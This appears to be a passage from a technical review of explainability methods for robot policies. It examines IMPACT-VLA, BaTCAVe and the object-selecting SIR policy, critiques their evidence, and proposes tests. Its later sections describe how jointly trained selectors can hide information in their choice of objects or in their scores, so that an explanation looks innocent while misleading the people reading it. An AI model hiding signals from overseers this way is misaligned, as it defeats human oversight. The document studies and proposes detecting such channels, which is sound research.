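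An importance ranking can be checked by replacing the same information in several ways and seeing whether the ranking holds. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, did this for whole inputs, such as everything from one camera during one stage of a task, using an average image, uniform grey, blur and random noise. The rank correlations between replacement methods were between 0.73 and 0.82, and the three most important inputs were largely the same. They advise relying on the ranking and not on the size of the effects, which may partly reflect unfamiliar images. Because all four replacements produce unfamiliar images, they could still distort the ranking in the same way, so the safest evidence comes from scenes that the simulator or camera has produced normally.

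### Effects over a whole run

ISS measures the change in the next action, whereas IMPACT-VLA measures whether the task succeeds. Kim and Park applied it to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that outputs eight actions at a time, on 30 tasks from LIBERO.

For each task, they divided one successful run into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed character. Each phase has four inputs: the external camera, the wrist camera, the readings of the robot's own position, and the instruction. A block is one input during one phase, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks. To test a set of blocks, they restarted from the same initial scene, replaced the inputs in all the other blocks, and let the policy run to the end. The cameras kept recording the results of the robot's actions, so an early mistake affected everything that followed.

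The credit for each block is its Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings. The experimenter starts with every input replaced, then restores the blocks one at a time in random order and records how the outcome changes at each step. A block's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. Kim and Park estimate this average from 128 random orders. With 20 blocks, this takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for one task and one type of replacement. Computing the exact value would require testing 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. In artificial problems where they could compute the exact values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

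In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases. On the tasks that vary the goal, for example, the instruction mattered most in the early phases, and the wrist camera and position readings mattered more later. A map averaged over the whole run would not show these changes.

Kim and Park then removed the highest-ranked blocks and scored each ranking by how much success fell, with higher scores being better. Their ranking scored 0.810, a ranking by the immediate change in the action scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278. So the immediate change is informative but misses some of what the task needs. The comparison somewhat favours IMPACT-VLA, since its ranking uses the same replacement images and measure of success as the test. When they kept only the highest-ranked blocks and replaced everything else, the robot rarely succeeded under any ranking.

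Kim and Park also found inputs that partly substitute for each other. Among pairs of overlapping early and late blocks, restoring the late block raised the success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the early block was intact and 8.2 points when it was missing. They had selected the pairs for this pattern, so the figures show how large the overlap was but do not independently confirm it. In new runs, the strongest pairs still overlapped, though less than before.

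This method can show that the wrist camera mattered while the gripper was closing, but not which part of the image mattered. It also needs thousands of runs from an identical starting scene, which is practical only in simulation. Kim and Park tested only one policy and one reference run per task.

### Ranking human concepts

A saliency map can highlight the region that matters without showing which property of that region matters. In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) give the example of a highlighted car, where the network might be responding to the car's model or its colour. Their method, BaTCAVe, tests properties that a person names in advance.

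To test the concept "dark", the user collects images of dark things and images of light things, feeds both to the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds a direction v in the space of activations that separates the two groups. The concept counts as supporting an output for a given input if moving the activations a little way along v would raise that output. The score is the share of test inputs for which the concept supports the output. Many directions may separate the groups about equally well, so BaTCAVe estimates a probability distribution over v and reports the average score with its spread. Sagar and colleagues advise ignoring the score if the classifier cannot separate the groups.

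Sagar and colleagues tested BaTCAVe on a small wheeled robot whose network they had fine-tuned on 175 pictures of an orange box and 175 pictures of free space. The network reached 100% accuracy on held-out images. They described the training to 20 engineering students, many of whom guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange. BaTCAVe scored darkness higher than orange, and when the researchers gradually changed the brightness of the box, the network's confidence changed too. Ordinary saliency maps highlighted the box, which was consistent with the network using either its colour or its darkness. After they retrained only the last layer, orange became more prominent than darkness.

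The brightness experiment is an intervention, and it makes the finding much more convincing than the score alone. The score counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size, so a concept with a tiny but consistent influence can score 1. The reported spread can also add little information to the mean. In the cube-lifting task, the gripper's orientation scores 0.42 ± 0.49, but any list of zeros and ones with a mean of 0.42 has a spread of 0.49. As Sagar and colleagues say, the quality of the explanation also depends on which concepts the user thinks of testing. If the network had responded to the box's sharp corners, testing colour, darkness and distance would not have revealed it.

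### From pixels to action

Perturbation methods have two advantages over reading an exposed step. They work on any policy that an experimenter can run, even one with no readable intermediate step, and they cover every route from the camera to the action. In the toy door policy, moving the door in front of the camera changes both the display and the hidden copy, so the test measures the door's full effect on the arm.

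For the same reason, the test cannot measure how much of that effect passed through the display. But if the policy exposes a step, an experimenter can compute one map for the step and another for the action, using the same masks and noise. If blurring part of the scene changes the action but leaves the exposed step exactly the same, information about the scene has reached the action by bypassing the step.

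Rudin's objection to saliency maps still applies to both, because neither would show what the policy computes from a region of the image. A bright patch around a door handle could come from a policy that tracks the handle or from one that stops whenever that part of the image gets dark. These two policies would behave differently if the lighting changed. An exposed step such as "handle at 20 cm" is more specific and, if faithful, rules out the second policy.

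## A policy that selects the objects it acts on

Mattes and colleagues presented Structured Image Representations (SIR) at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. This policy, mentioned earlier, picks a few objects out of a scene graph and computes the robot's next movements from them. The selected objects are listed by name, such as "Sink" and "PandaGripper", so people can read what the robot acted on.

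### From a camera image to ten actions

In the task of closing a microwave door, for example, two fixed cameras record the kitchen from the left and the right. In the main experiments, the simulator supplies the exact outline of every object, so no object is missed at this stage. Each object becomes a node in a scene graph, as do the walls, the floor and the robot. The robot's arm appears as "PandaMobile" and its gripper as "PandaGripper".

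Each node starts as a vector with two parts. The first part contains the image coordinates of the four corners and centre of the object's bounding box. The second contains 37 numbers, in which a small convolutional network encodes the part of the image inside the box. Mattes and colleagues trained that network beforehand on recorded demonstrations to reconstruct image crops like these.

The graph is fully connected, so twenty objects produce 190 edges, each recording the distance between two objects. Because the graph includes every object in view, a reader can't tell from it which ones mattered.

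To narrow it down, a two-layer transformer gives each node n a score, NS(n). The instruction adjusts the transformer's normalisation layers, so the same kitchen can get different scores for "close the microwave" and "turn on the tap". The policy then keeps the k nodes with the highest scores, where k depends on the task and matches the number of objects that the task involves. Each node receives a weight:

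NW(n) = NS(n) if n is among the k selected nodes, and 0 otherwise.

The selected nodes go into a graph neural network, which works by message passing: each node updates its vector using the vectors of its neighbours. SIR does this twice, and learned attention scores set how much each neighbour counts. It also multiplies every message between nodes u and v by

EdgeWeight(u, v) = NW(u) · NW(v).

If either node has weight 0, the message is 0. Finally, a pooling step combines the nodes into one vector for the whole scene. With Xₙ for the vector of node n after message passing, the formula is

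GraphEmbedding = Σₙ NW(n) Xₙ / (number of nodes with NW(n) > 0).

Mattes and colleagues describe this as the mean over the selected nodes, which is exact only if all their scores are 1. Suppose the policy keeps the arm, the gripper and the microwave with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and each Xₙ is the single number 10. The embedding is then (10 + 8 + 3) / 3 = 7. The microwave contributes only a seventh of it, which a list of the three names would not show.

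The action generator receives the graph embedding and an encoding of the instruction, and outputs a chunk of 10 actions from a single observation. Most of the experiments use the Multimodal Diffusion Transformer (MDT), which generates actions by diffusion. Some use a transformer trained by plain behaviour cloning. Neither receives the camera image itself or, in this setup, readings from the robot's joints, so the generator can learn where the arm is only from the nodes that show the robot.

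### How training shapes the selection

Mattes and colleagues train the scoring module, the graph network and the action generator together to reproduce the demonstrated actions. The top-k cut complicates this because raising a rejected node's score from 0.42 to 0.43 usually leaves its weight at 0, so the derivative is zero and gives no signal for changing the score. They therefore use the error's derivative with respect to the node's weight as if it were the derivative with respect to its score. A rejected node's score can then rise if a larger weight on that node would have reduced the error.

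A second problem was that the scores tended to converge to similar values, which made the ranking close to arbitrary. The soft histogram loss, which has a weight of 0.1 in training, counteracts this. It sorts the scores into bins between 0 and 1, counting each score partly towards several neighbouring bins so that the histogram is differentiable, and penalises the squared difference between this histogram and a flat one.

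More common methods of shrinking a graph, such as a penalty on the total weight of its nodes, kept either every node or none. Mattes and colleagues think this happened because the objects' positions in the data correlate so strongly, or matter so little, that no node has much of an advantage over the others. The histogram loss still produces a ranking because it spreads the scores out even when the objects are equally useful.

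For each task, a person specifies in advance which nodes should matter, and the L1 guidance loss pushes their weights up and the other nodes' weights down. For the microwave task, it would favour the microwave over the fridge. The policy can still leave the microwave out if other nodes are more useful for imitating the demonstrations.

SIR's selections therefore reflect both what helped the policy imitate and what people told it to select. Mattes and colleagues also trained a version called TopK, which has no guidance loss and uses the same k for every task. They rely mainly on TopK to examine which objects a policy picks, because people did not tell it what to select.

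### Removing objects before they can exchange information

Several older graph networks also select nodes, but they do it after or between rounds of message passing, which is too late for the selection to serve as an explanation. Suppose a cup's node holds the number 30, a plate's node holds 10, and one round of message passing replaces both numbers with their average, 20. If the network then deletes the cup's node, the plate's node still depends on where the cup was, and a reader who sees only "plate" will be misled.

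Other methods remove edges but keep all the nodes. In a fully connected graph this changes little, because information can usually still travel between two objects through a third.

SIR sets the weights before message passing begins, so a rejected node sends nothing to the others and adds nothing to the pooled vector. Mattes and colleagues believe they are the first to learn node removal end to end at this point in the network. They call SIR intrinsically explainable because selection comes before message passing. They also claim, based on the network's architecture, that the selected subgraph is a bottleneck, although whether a node makes the top k still depends on the scores of all the others.

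### Results in simulated kitchens

The main tests use RoboCasa, a simulator that Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues (2024), in *RoboCasa*, built around 120 kitchen scenes and more than 2,500 objects. It has 25 "atomic" tasks, each involving one basic skill such as opening a door or turning a knob. Mattes and colleagues used 24 of them and left out navigation, as did *Towards Fusing Point Cloud and Visual Representations for Imitation Learning* (2025). (*RoboCasa365* (2026) has since extended the suite to 65 atomic tasks and 300 longer ones.)

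Every policy was trained twice from different random seeds, and each version was run 100 times per task. The distractor test added three to nine objects to the scene.

| Policy | Average success rate (%) | With added distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Images, no graph | 14.81 | 11.52 |
| Full graph, no selection | 16.98 | 16.29 |
| Random removal of nodes | 5.48 | not reported |
| Learned removal without histogram loss | 9.60 | not reported |
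| All nodes above a threshold score | 17.17 | 16.67 |
| TopK | 18.44 | 15.54 |
| SIR | 19.50 | 19.23 |

All these success rates are low. The benchmark is hard for imitation learning. Nasiriany and colleagues collected 50 human demonstrations per atomic task, each in a randomly chosen kitchen, and found that these were not enough to solve most of the tasks. On the eight pick-and-place tasks, SIR had an average success rate of 0.12%, compared with 1.19% for the image policy.

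The improvement is also uneven across tasks. On the three tasks with levers at the sink, SIR succeeded in 48.50% of runs and the image policy in 23.67%. These tasks account for about two thirds of SIR's overall advantage over the image policy. SIR did slightly worse than the image policy on drawers, and Mattes and colleagues note that it was the best variant on only four of the 24 tasks.

Removing nodes at random did far worse than keeping them all, so it matters which nodes are kept. But random removal will often take out the arm and the gripper, the policy's only information about where its body is, and this may account for much of the drop in performance. The result is therefore weaker evidence that it matters whether the sink or the microwave is kept.

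SIR and the full graph, which makes no selection, both lost almost no performance when distractors appeared. The robustness therefore seems to come from representing the scene as separate objects, with outlines supplied by the simulator, rather than from choosing among them. TopK lost 2.9 points, nearly as much as the image policy, perhaps because the new objects took some of its fixed number of places. On doors, however, every policy did worse with distractors, and SIR fell from 30.25% to 23.12%.

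A real robot would not have the supplied outlines, so Mattes and colleagues replaced them with the output of DETR, an object detector that they fine-tuned. They tested this only on policies with the full graph and a separate graph for each camera. Success fell from 16.65% to 12.33% with crops alone as node features, and from 15.90% to 12.50% with crops and box positions. Both results with DETR are below the image policy's 14.81%. The policies had trained on perfect outlines, so Mattes and colleagues cannot tell whether detected outlines are worse in themselves or merely unfamiliar. They propose training on detected outlines to find out.

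The action generator also matters. With the behaviour-cloning transformer instead of MDT, the full graph reached only 11.77%, below the 14.48% for images, though SIR was still highest at 16.27%. Another set of runs with MDT added the camera on the robot's wrist. Images then reached 24.5% and SIR 27.6%. The printed average for the full graph is 30.5%, but its 24 task results average 27.9%. By either figure, selecting objects was no better than keeping all of them once the policy had a close-up view.

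On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark where the robot attempts up to five tasks in a row, the image policy completed 1.5 tasks on average and TopK completed 1.4. The two full-graph policies completed 1.3 and 1.2. Mattes and colleagues call these results preliminary and expect tuning the selection to help. They do not report a CALVIN result for SIR with its guidance loss.

### What the policies selected

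To summarise the selections over many runs, Mattes and colleagues compute for each object n

pₙ = (number of selected subgraphs containing n) / (number of scene graphs containing n).

Dividing by the scenes that contain n matters because kitchens contain different objects. If a microwave has p = 1, the policy selects it at every time step in every kitchen that has one, even if most kitchens don't. When all the values are close to 0 or 1, the policy is choosing consistently. A value near 0.5 could mean that the policy picks the object in half the kitchens or for half of each run.

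They distinguish three outcomes: the selection a person would expect, one with extra objects, and one with expected objects missing. The last two interest them most. The main examples come from two tasks, closing a single door on either a cabinet or a microwave, and closing a drawer. In the table below, the success rates are averages over both seeds, while the selection frequencies come from one trained version of each policy.

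| Task | Policy | Success (%) | Arm selected (%) | Gripper selected (%) | Target selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close single door | SIR | 65.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 | microwave 9.9, cabinet 2.0 |
| Close single door | TopK | 60.0 | 98.9 | 69.7 | microwave 76.3, cabinet 78.0 |
| Close drawer | TopK | 81.5 | 99.7 | 33.9 | drawer 11.2 |
| Close drawer | SIR | 80.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | drawer 99.6 |

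On the door task, SIR kept the robot's own nodes but almost always left out the door it was supposed to close, despite a guidance loss that rewarded including it. It still succeeded in about two thirds of runs. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the data contain a strong positional bias. If the door is always in much the same place relative to the robot, the policy can repeat a fixed movement and correct it using only observations of the robot's arm. Randomly chosen kitchens don't rule this out, because the robot could start from a similar position in front of the door in each one.

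They also point out that SIR beat TopK on this task by more than five percentage points while ignoring the door. Each figure comes from only 200 runs, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The image policy reached 63.0% and the full graph 64.0%, so a safer conclusion is that ignoring the door did not noticeably hurt performance.

On the drawer task, TopK selected the drawer only 11% of the time, but it selected the oven, the microwave and the window whenever they were present. Mattes and colleagues suspect a spurious correlation in the demonstrations, where the position of an oven might indicate where the drawer is, or at least provide enough information to finish the task. They see the drawer's low selection rate as another sign of positional bias.

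For the same task, the other version of TopK, trained from a different seed, most often chose the arm, the gripper, a toaster and two of the small objects on the counter. A different list is to be expected if several sets of objects work equally well, but it means that the oven's presence in the first list is a fact about one trained network and perhaps not about the data.

In the supplement, Mattes and colleagues add that an odd selection indicates a bias in the data only if the policy does better than the baselines. A policy that hardly works may select arbitrary objects because it failed to learn. TopK does not clearly meet this condition on the drawer task, since the image policy succeeded in 85.5% of runs. TopK's selections were more consistent for opening a double door than for closing a single door, which is an easier task, and Mattes and colleagues suggest that policies learn to identify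 more informative objects as tasks get harder. The condition weakens this comparison too, because TopK opened the double door in only 5.5% of runs.

SIR's selections can look sensible even when it fails at the task. When turning off the tap, it kept the arm, the gripper and the sink in nearly every step, and hardly anything else. It succeeded in 69.0% of those runs, compared with 24.0% for images. When moving an object from the counter to the stove, it included the stove 99% of the time and the object 92% of the time, but never completed the task.

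### A filter that always picks the right objects

*Compose by Focus* (Qi, Chen and Yang, 2025) also feeds a scene graph to a policy, but the policy does not choose the objects in it. A vision-language model identifies the objects relevant to the instruction, and a segmentation network called Grounded SAM outlines only those. A vision-language model also adds relations such as "grasp" or "inside". The policy receives this small graph, a description of the skill and the robot's pose.

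They wanted robots to combine skills learned separately. They trained policies on single skills in uncluttered scenes, then tested them on five tasks that required several skills among other objects. An image-based diffusion policy completed between 0 and 52% of the steps, depending on the task, and the graph policy between 78 and 93%. On the single skills, both had succeeded in more than 90% of trials.

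Mattes and colleagues object that such a filter would have hidden their most important findings. A vision-language model asked what matters for closing a drawer would select the drawer and leave out the oven. The graph would then look correct whatever the policy did with it, because the filter, not imitation learning, would have chosen the objects.

The argument is convincing for positional bias. A policy that receives the door's node can ignore it and repeat a fixed movement, and the list of objects will still include the door. The oven case is different because the policy can't use the oven to find the drawer if the filter removes it, so the filter eliminates that shortcut as well as concealing it. Someone who only wants a robot that works in a cluttered kitchen might prefer this, but it removes a clue to what is wrong with the demonstrations.

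A milder version of the same objection applies to SIR's guidance loss. On the drawer task, SIR included the drawer 99.6% of the time and TopK 11.2%, yet their success rates were within one percentage point. Mattes and colleagues see no conflict between SIR's selection and their claim that the drawer's position is unimportant, because the loss explicitly encourages SIR to include the drawer. That seems right, but a reader who saw only SIR's selection would then have had no reason to suspect a bias. The door task shows that the guidance does not always have this effect.

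### The comparison with Grad-CAM

Mattes and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps, the coarse overlays described in the previous section, for the drawer-closing task. They show frames 20, 70, 120 and 170 of one run. The highlighted area moves between the arm, the gripper and the counter or drawer, and over the whole run it covers nearly the entire image. They conclude that the maps are inconsistent. They also conclude that the maps are too imprecise to help anyone understand the policy or the data, because the highlighted regions do not correspond to objects.

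These maps come from the image policy, which has no scene graph and selects no objects. SIR's subgraphs come from another network with different inputs, so the comparison is between explanations of two different policies. The image policy may have used different parts of the scene at different moments, in which case a shifting map would be accurate. Four frames from a single run are also a small sample compared with selection frequencies computed over 100 runs.

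Like the Grad-CAM maps, TopK's selections on the same task were widely spread. The most frequent included the oven, the microwave, the window, the wall, the counter and the sink, which together take up a good part of a kitchen. Mattes and colleagues treat this spread as a discovery about the data, but they count the spread of the Grad-CAM maps against the method. TopK's selections are still easier to act on because they name objects, so an engineer can check whether ovens and drawers appear together in the demonstrations.

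A proper comparison would apply both methods to SIR itself, for example by checking whether blurring the drawer changes the arm's movement in runs where SIR doesn't select the drawer.

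## What the selected objects leave unverified

SIR's action generator gets information about the scene only from the selected part of the graph, and Mattes and colleagues infer from this that the selected part explains the robot's actions. But a person reads only a list of object names, such as "PandaGripper" and "Sink", while the generator also gets each selected object's position, an encoding of the image inside its bounding box and, in the published formulas, a score. The selection also depends on the whole scene, including the objects the policy leaves out.

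### A message in the choice of objects

Suppose the graph has 12 nodes and the policy keeps 3 of them. There are

(12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 220

possible selections, so the choice alone can carry up to log₂ 220 ≈ 7.8 bits of information. Whether a door is on the left or the right takes one bit.

A policy could use its choice of objects to pass on which side the door is on. Suppose it always keeps the arm and the gripper, and adds the toaster when the door is on the left or the sink when the door is on the right. The door's node has weight 0, so it sends no messages and adds nothing to the pooled vector, but the generator can still learn to steer left whenever it receives the toaster. Someone who read "arm, gripper, toaster" would wrongly conclude that the robot had ignored the door, and might search the demonstrations for a link between toasters and doors.

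SIR's design allows this because the transformer that scores the nodes processes all of them together, so the toaster's score can depend on where the door is. Removing the door before message passing doesn't prevent this, because the scores have already been computed.

The 7.8 bits are an upper limit. If the arm and the gripper always take two of the three places, ten candidates remain for the third, which leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A selection that never changes carries no information. When SIR turned off the tap, it kept the arm, the gripper and the sink in nearly every step, so its selections could carry hardly any information.

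On the task of closing a single door, SIR again kept the arm and the gripper almost always, but its other choices varied. According to one set of figures in the supplement, it kept the dishwasher in 21% of the graphs that contained one, the fridge in 20% and the coffee machine in 18%. Some of this variation must come from differences between kitchens, but the choices could also have encoded the door's position, which Mattes and colleagues conclude the policy did not need for this task.

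### Selectors that learn a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report an extreme case of such a code in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They analysed methods that jointly train a selector, which picks a few features of the input, and a predictor, which guesses the answer from those features alone. One of these methods, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when the predictor saw a single pixel of each 784-pixel image. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector had the whole image, so it could identify the digit and encode it in the location of the pixel it picked.

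They prove that training can favour this outcome. If the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and training penalises larger selections, then the best solution keeps at most one feature, because the selector can assign a different feature to each answer. When the input leaves the answer uncertain, each pattern of selected features can stand for a different set of probabilities.

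Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best solution leaves out any feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Suppose a robot should pull a cupboard's left handle when a mug blocks the right one. A policy could select the left handle whenever the mug is in the way and never select the mug, although the mug determined what the robot did. In three synthetic tests with one such feature, the jointly trained methods selected it in 24 to 62% of cases. In theory they should never have selected it, and Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete training or to a limit that allowed more selections than needed.

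EVAL-X is an evaluator designed to detect codes. It learns to predict the answer from random subsets of features, each kept with probability one half, so it cannot learn what a particular selection stands for. When given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, close to guessing. Retraining an ordinary predictor on the selected pixels would not have exposed the problem, because the new predictor could learn the same code.

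However, EVAL-X can miss an encoded label when the selected content itself correlates with that label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that encode the predicted label by picking words associated with it. With ten words per review, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7% of the time, which was above the cutoff, so the explanations were not flagged as encoded.

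Graph explanations have a related weakness. The graph information bottleneck, a common objective for finding an explanatory subgraph, rewards the subgraph for predicting the answer and penalises it for retaining other information about the graph. According to *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), this objective permits a subgraph that signals the answer but is otherwise independent of the input.

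SIR's joint training makes such codes possible, but the proofs don't apply to it directly. SIR keeps a fixed number of nodes and isn't penalized for each one, so leaving out the door has no benefit when there is room to include it. Specifying robot actions also takes more information than specifying a digit label. A choice among 220 selections can distinguish left from right, but it can't specify ten successive arm movements to the millimetre. If SIR uses a code, it is more likely to convey something coarse, such as the side from which to approach the door, and that may be enough for the generator on an easy task.

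### Evidence from text classifiers

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) looked for such signals in models that highlight part of a text and then classify the text using only those words. Researchers had called these highlights faithful because the classifier provably receives nothing else, and the argument for SIR is essentially the same.

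Researchers trained a separate network to guess each model's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one model on film reviews, the guesses were right 69.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. On news articles with four possible topics, they were right 41.4% and 42.4% of the time for two models, against 25% by chance. On another dataset, the guesses for one model were practically no better than chance (33.45% against 33.33%). The positions also revealed a little about the decisions of a model whose two parts learn separately, with 54.2% of guesses right on the film reviews.

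Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information in a way its reader would not expect, as the toaster does when it stands for "left". Their experiment shows that the positions carried information and that the design does nothing to stop a classifier from using it. They caution that this doesn't prove the classifiers used the positions.

### Scores as a second channel

The pooling formula multiplies each selected node's vector by its score, and the transformer computes that score from the whole scene. Suppose one component of the gripper's vector is always 10, and the gripper's score is 0.9 when the door is on the left and 0.8 when it is on the right. The gripper then adds 9 or 8 to the sum, so the generator can infer which side the door is on even though the list of names stays the same. If the generator could distinguish 16 levels in each of three scores, the scores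 would carry 12 bits, which is more than the choice of objects carries. The scores also multiply the messages between nodes, so information about the rest of the scene can reach the generator that way too.

Mattes and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this channel exists. Their formulas keep the score, but they describe the pooling as a plain mean, which implies a weight of exactly 1 for every selected node. The supplement's reference to "hard masks" may imply the same. If SIR uses the scores as the formulas specify, the histogram loss helps to keep the channel open by spreading the scores between 0 and 1. With 12 evenly spread scores, the top three would lie between about 0.75 and 1.

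Engineers could stop the weights from carrying a message by setting every selected node's weight to 1 when the policy computes an action, while still using the scores' derivatives in training. But the choice of objects could still carry a message.

### What the gripper's crop shows

SIR encodes the image inside each object's bounding box, which usually contains other things too. An arm 10 pixels wide that stretches diagonally across a box of 100 by 100 pixels covers about 14% of it, and the rest shows whatever is behind or beside the arm. When the gripper reaches for a door, its box probably includes part of the door.

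Mattes and colleagues describe cropping the box and encoding the crop, but do not mention masking out the background, which would be easy because the simulator supplies exact object outlines. The encoder was trained to reconstruct whole crops, so it was rewarded for representing the background as well as the object.

This weakens their conclusion that SIR closed the door by repeating a fixed movement. If the gripper's crop shows the edge of the door, the policy may have been using information about the door from the object labeled "PandaGripper". Even masking might not remove all of that information, because a door that partly hides the gripper also changes the gripper's visible shape.

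Large objects make the problem worse. On the drawer task, TopK selected the drawer in only 11% of graphs but the wall in 85%. A wall's bounding box probably covers much of the image, including any drawers in front of the wall. Compressing that crop into 37 numbers leaves only a coarse picture, though perhaps enough to show where the drawers are.

The success rates suggest that the crops contain something useful besides each object's identity. When one graph covered both cameras, the policy closed a single door in 64.0% of runs if the nodes held crops and box positions, and in 47.5% if they held object labels instead of crops. With a separate graph for each camera, the figures were 59.0% and 54.0%. The extra information might be how far open the door is. These experiments don't show whether the gripper's crop contained that information, because the door's own node was always in the graph.

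### Pressure towards the expected answer

Two of SIR's settings, the task-specific k and the guidance loss, favour the selection people expect. On their project page, Mattes and colleagues describe the expected subgraph as the one the model "was trained to predict". When SIR produces that subgraph, the result is plausible partly because of this training.

The paper does not list the designated objects for each task, which makes the robot's own nodes hard to interpret. On the drawer task, both trained versions of SIR kept the gripper in more than 99% of graphs. One version of TopK kept it in 78%, and in the other it was not among the five most frequently selected objects. The guidance loss may have favoured the gripper. If it also did so on the door task, the gripper's presence there is weak evidence that the policy needed it.

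Jacovi and Goldberg describe another danger of training a selector to match human choices. In their example, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". A selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" but, having learned to imitate human highlights, pass on only "disappointed". The classifier then also labels the review negative, and the mistake looks innocent to a reader. Similarly, the policy in SIR could use the oven to compute which direction to move, keep the drawer as the guidance loss encourages, and encode the direction in the drawer's score.

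Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in explanations is an ethical issue, because someone who wants to understand a decision does not want a system optimised to persuade them that the decision was right. SIR's guidance loss could also have that persuasive effect on a reader, even though Mattes and colleagues added it to help the policy focus and it coincided with a slightly higher success rate.

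TopK has no guidance loss, so it avoids this pressure, which is why Mattes and colleagues mostly rely on it. But it keeps the same number of objects on every task. If the policy needs only the arm to close a drawer, TopK must still select other objects to fill the remaining places. The histogram loss ranks these objects even if they are equally useless, so an oven that appears in every selection may be there only to fill a place.

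The variant that keeps every node scoring above a threshold does not select a fixed number of nodes. In one set of figures for the drawer task, the five nodes it selects most often are the arm, window, sink, toaster and oven, not the drawer. This is some evidence that the policy did not need the drawer's node. It is weaker evidence that the policy needed the oven's, because the histogram loss spreads the scores evenly and so pushes some nodes above the threshold whether or not they are useful.

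### How strong is the evidence for bias?

The supplement compares the two trained versions of each policy on six tasks. On three tasks, Mattes and colleagues found that the policies consistently relied on the designated objects. On the other three, both versions selected the arm and the gripper, but the other objects they selected differed and seemed arbitrary. The researchers take such selections as a sign of bias in the data only where the policy outperforms the baselines.

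None of the three tasks with arbitrary selections clearly meets that condition. SIR opened a drawer in 12.0% of runs, compared with 14.0% for the image policy, and it never moved an object from the counter to the stove. It closed a double door in 33.0% of runs, more than the image policy's 30.0% but less than the 36.0% for a version of the image policy that also fed the instruction into its image encoder.

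The two main examples are also doubtful by this standard, because TopK did worse than the image policy on the drawer, and SIR beat the image policy by only 2.5 percentage points on the single door.

A short calculation shows how easily chance could produce SIR's lead over TopK on the door task, 65.5% against 60.0% over 200 runs each. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

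√(0.655 × 0.345 / 200 + 0.600 × 0.400 / 200) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 5.5 points is about 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. It would take about 620 runs per policy for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 200 runs come from only two trained networks, and runs of the same network share its quirks.

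For the drawer, TopK succeeded in 81.5% of runs and the image policy in 85.5%. The same calculation gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so TopK's 4-point deficit is also about 1.1 standard errors. The condition requires TopK to be better than the image policy, but the data don't show that it is either better or worse.

That condition may be stricter than necessary. It is meant to exclude policies that select odd objects because they failed to learn the task. A policy with randomly removed nodes closed the drawer in only 18.5% of runs, so TopK had clearly learned something. The main gap in the argument is that a successful policy may not use every object it selects, and may also use objects it did not select.

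### What an unexpected selection is good for

Mattes and colleagues word their conclusions more cautiously on the project page than in the paper. There, they write that an unexpected object "could indicate" a spurious correlation, and that a missing one "could mean" the robot can solve the task from positional bias. Read this way, the selections are hypotheses about the data, and Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps similarly.

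The selected objects are useful as hypotheses because an unexpected selection gives engineers a reason to check the demonstrations. If SIR leaves out the door, an engineer can measure how much the door's starting position relative to the robot varies across the demonstrations. If it hardly varies, the positional bias is real, whether or not the gripper's crop showed the door. If TopK keeps selecting the oven, the engineer can check how well the oven's position predicts the drawer's. Neither check requires the selection to be faithful, and both could lead to better training data.

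Using the selection to explain a particular run is riskier. Suppose a robot knocks over a glass that is not among the selected objects. An investigator who relied on the selection would conclude that the glass had no influence on the movement, but the existing evidence does not support that conclusion.

### Tests on the policy itself

The simplest test is to move the door by, say, 10 cm while leaving the robot in place, and to compare the next chunk of actions before and after, using the same random noise for the action generator. If the planned movement stays the same at many points in many runs, SIR is repeating a fixed movement. If the movement follows the door although the door's node is never selected, information about the door is reaching the generator by another route. Mattes and colleagues added distractors to their scenes but report only how the success rates changed.

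To find the route, the experimenter can repeat the test while holding parts of the computation at their old values.

| Held at its old value when the door moves | How the door's new position can still reach the action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Choice of objects, scores, selected nodes' features |
| Choice of objects | Scores, selected nodes' features |
| Choice of objects and scores | Selected nodes' features |
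| Choice of objects, scores and selected nodes' features | No route; any change indicates an error in the code |

Suppose the planned movement shifts by 6 cm with nothing frozen, by 4 cm with the choice of objects frozen, and by 1 cm with the scores frozen as well. Then 2 cm of the shift came through the choice of objects, 3 cm through the scores, and 1 cm through the features, which include the crops. In a real network, these shares would depend somewhat on the order in which the experimenter froze the parts, because their effects can interact.

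A related test alters a removed object's node without redrawing the image. With the selection and the scores fixed, the action should not change, because the altered node has weight 0. If the policy then selects and scores again, any change in the action must have come through the selection or the scores, because the crops of the other objects are the same in both cases.

Moving the door doesn't show whether the policy uses the objects it selects. To test this, the experimenter can keep the oven in the selection but replace its features with those of an oven from a different recorded kitchen, and update its distances to the other nodes. Using real features avoids giving the network values unlike any in its training data, although their combination with the rest of the scene would still be new. If the arm's movement doesn't change, the oven was probably just filling a place in the selection.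 If the arm moves as though the drawer were somewhere else, the evidence for the spurious correlation is much stronger.

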